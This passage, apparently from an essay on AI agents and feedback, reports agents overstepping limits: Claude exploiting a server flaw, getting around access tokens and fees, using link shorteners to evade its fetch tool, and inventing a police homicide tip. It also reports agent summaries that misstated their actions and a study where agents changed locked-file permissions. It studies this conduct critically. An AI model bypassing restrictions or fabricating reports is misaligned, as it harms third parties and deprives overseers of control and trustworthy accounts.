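Acting less, if that means taking fewer steps, would have made things worse here. The careful method is to copy the files, count the copies and only then delete the originals. This takes more commands than moving the files directly, but everything is recoverable until the last step. If the folder is missing, the count will be wrong and the agent can stop before deleting the originals.

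### A false tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

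The company calls most of this behavior "persistence". By its definition, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. In these cases the agent did get feedback, a refusal, but treated it as an obstacle.

Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions of a locked file. When they lifted that block in one experiment, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions counts as a successful recovery in a testbed, but it could be a break-in on somebody else's server. A permission error can come from a misconfigured file or from an owner who wants to keep others out, and the message may be the same in both cases. An agent that can't tell which it is should ask whoever controls the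 file, because trying to bypass the restriction is itself the unwanted action.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Kaynar and colleagues' study, was running an automated test that had it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a police website, described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a sensitive form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page didn't describe a suspect.

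The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

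In this case the operator was the one without feedback. The logs recorded everything Claude had submitted, but nobody read them for 72 days, so they couldn't influence the next test. The spam filter blocked the other possible source of feedback, a complaint from the police. Claude had no sign that anyone was dissatisfied, and an agent that became cautious whenever its tools failed would have had no reason to do so here.

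The length of such a delay matters because automated tests repeat. Suppose a system makes 500 runs a day and one run in 1,000 does something harmful. An operator who reviews the logs every day will typically find the first case within two or three days. If discovery takes 72 days, about 36 cases will have occurred by then. The real rate is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed.

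Reading only the agent's own summaries saves an operator time but isn't safe. In tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, Baek and colleagues found cases where an agent's claims didn't match its actions, so a summary can be a false acknowledgement. The full log of tool calls is better evidence, and the state of the outside system is better still where the operator can check it.

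Rijo reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle new ones. Halting makes sense for tests, which can usually wait, but a company whose customers depend on its agents for daily work would lose much more by cutting them off.

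### Written rules for unclear effects

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's rules for the test prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. Anthropic's report acknowledges that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list like this is easy to check but covers only what its author thought of. A rule against irreversible actions would have been more useful here, since Claude could not withdraw the tip after sending it. Such a rule might also have blocked many harmless forms, but that matters little in a test whose only purpose is practice.

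OpenAI takes a more general approach in its Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave. The document distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To reduce the harm from mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within the bounds of its task.

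OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask about every detail, however. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Filling in details makes agents useful, but it is also what Claude did in the police tip, when it supplied the details of a sighting that had never happened. Controlling side effects has to prevent such a result, which requires the model to recognize that submitting a web form has consequences for real people.

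A lost confirmation doesn't fit exactly into either of OpenAI's two categories. The agent may have understood the task and carried it out correctly without knowing it. Asking the user is seldom the best response. Gupta could say where he wanted his files, but checking the computer was a better way to find out whether the folder existed. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a task and 5% of the replies are unclear, asking about each one would interrupt the user ten times. If it can settle nine of these cases by reading an account or listing a folder, the user gets one question and is more likely to give it proper attention. Asking fewer questions also reduces the risk of a queue like the one that held up Waymo's cars.

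The case for asking is strongest when the agent can neither undo an action nor check its effect afterward. Claude couldn't see what the police would do with the tip, so sending it would have taught Claude nothing useful. The time to pause was before it submitted the form. For the same reason, a developer who tests agents on live websites could let them fill in forms but require a person's approval to submit them. If nobody is available to approve, the form can stay unsent.
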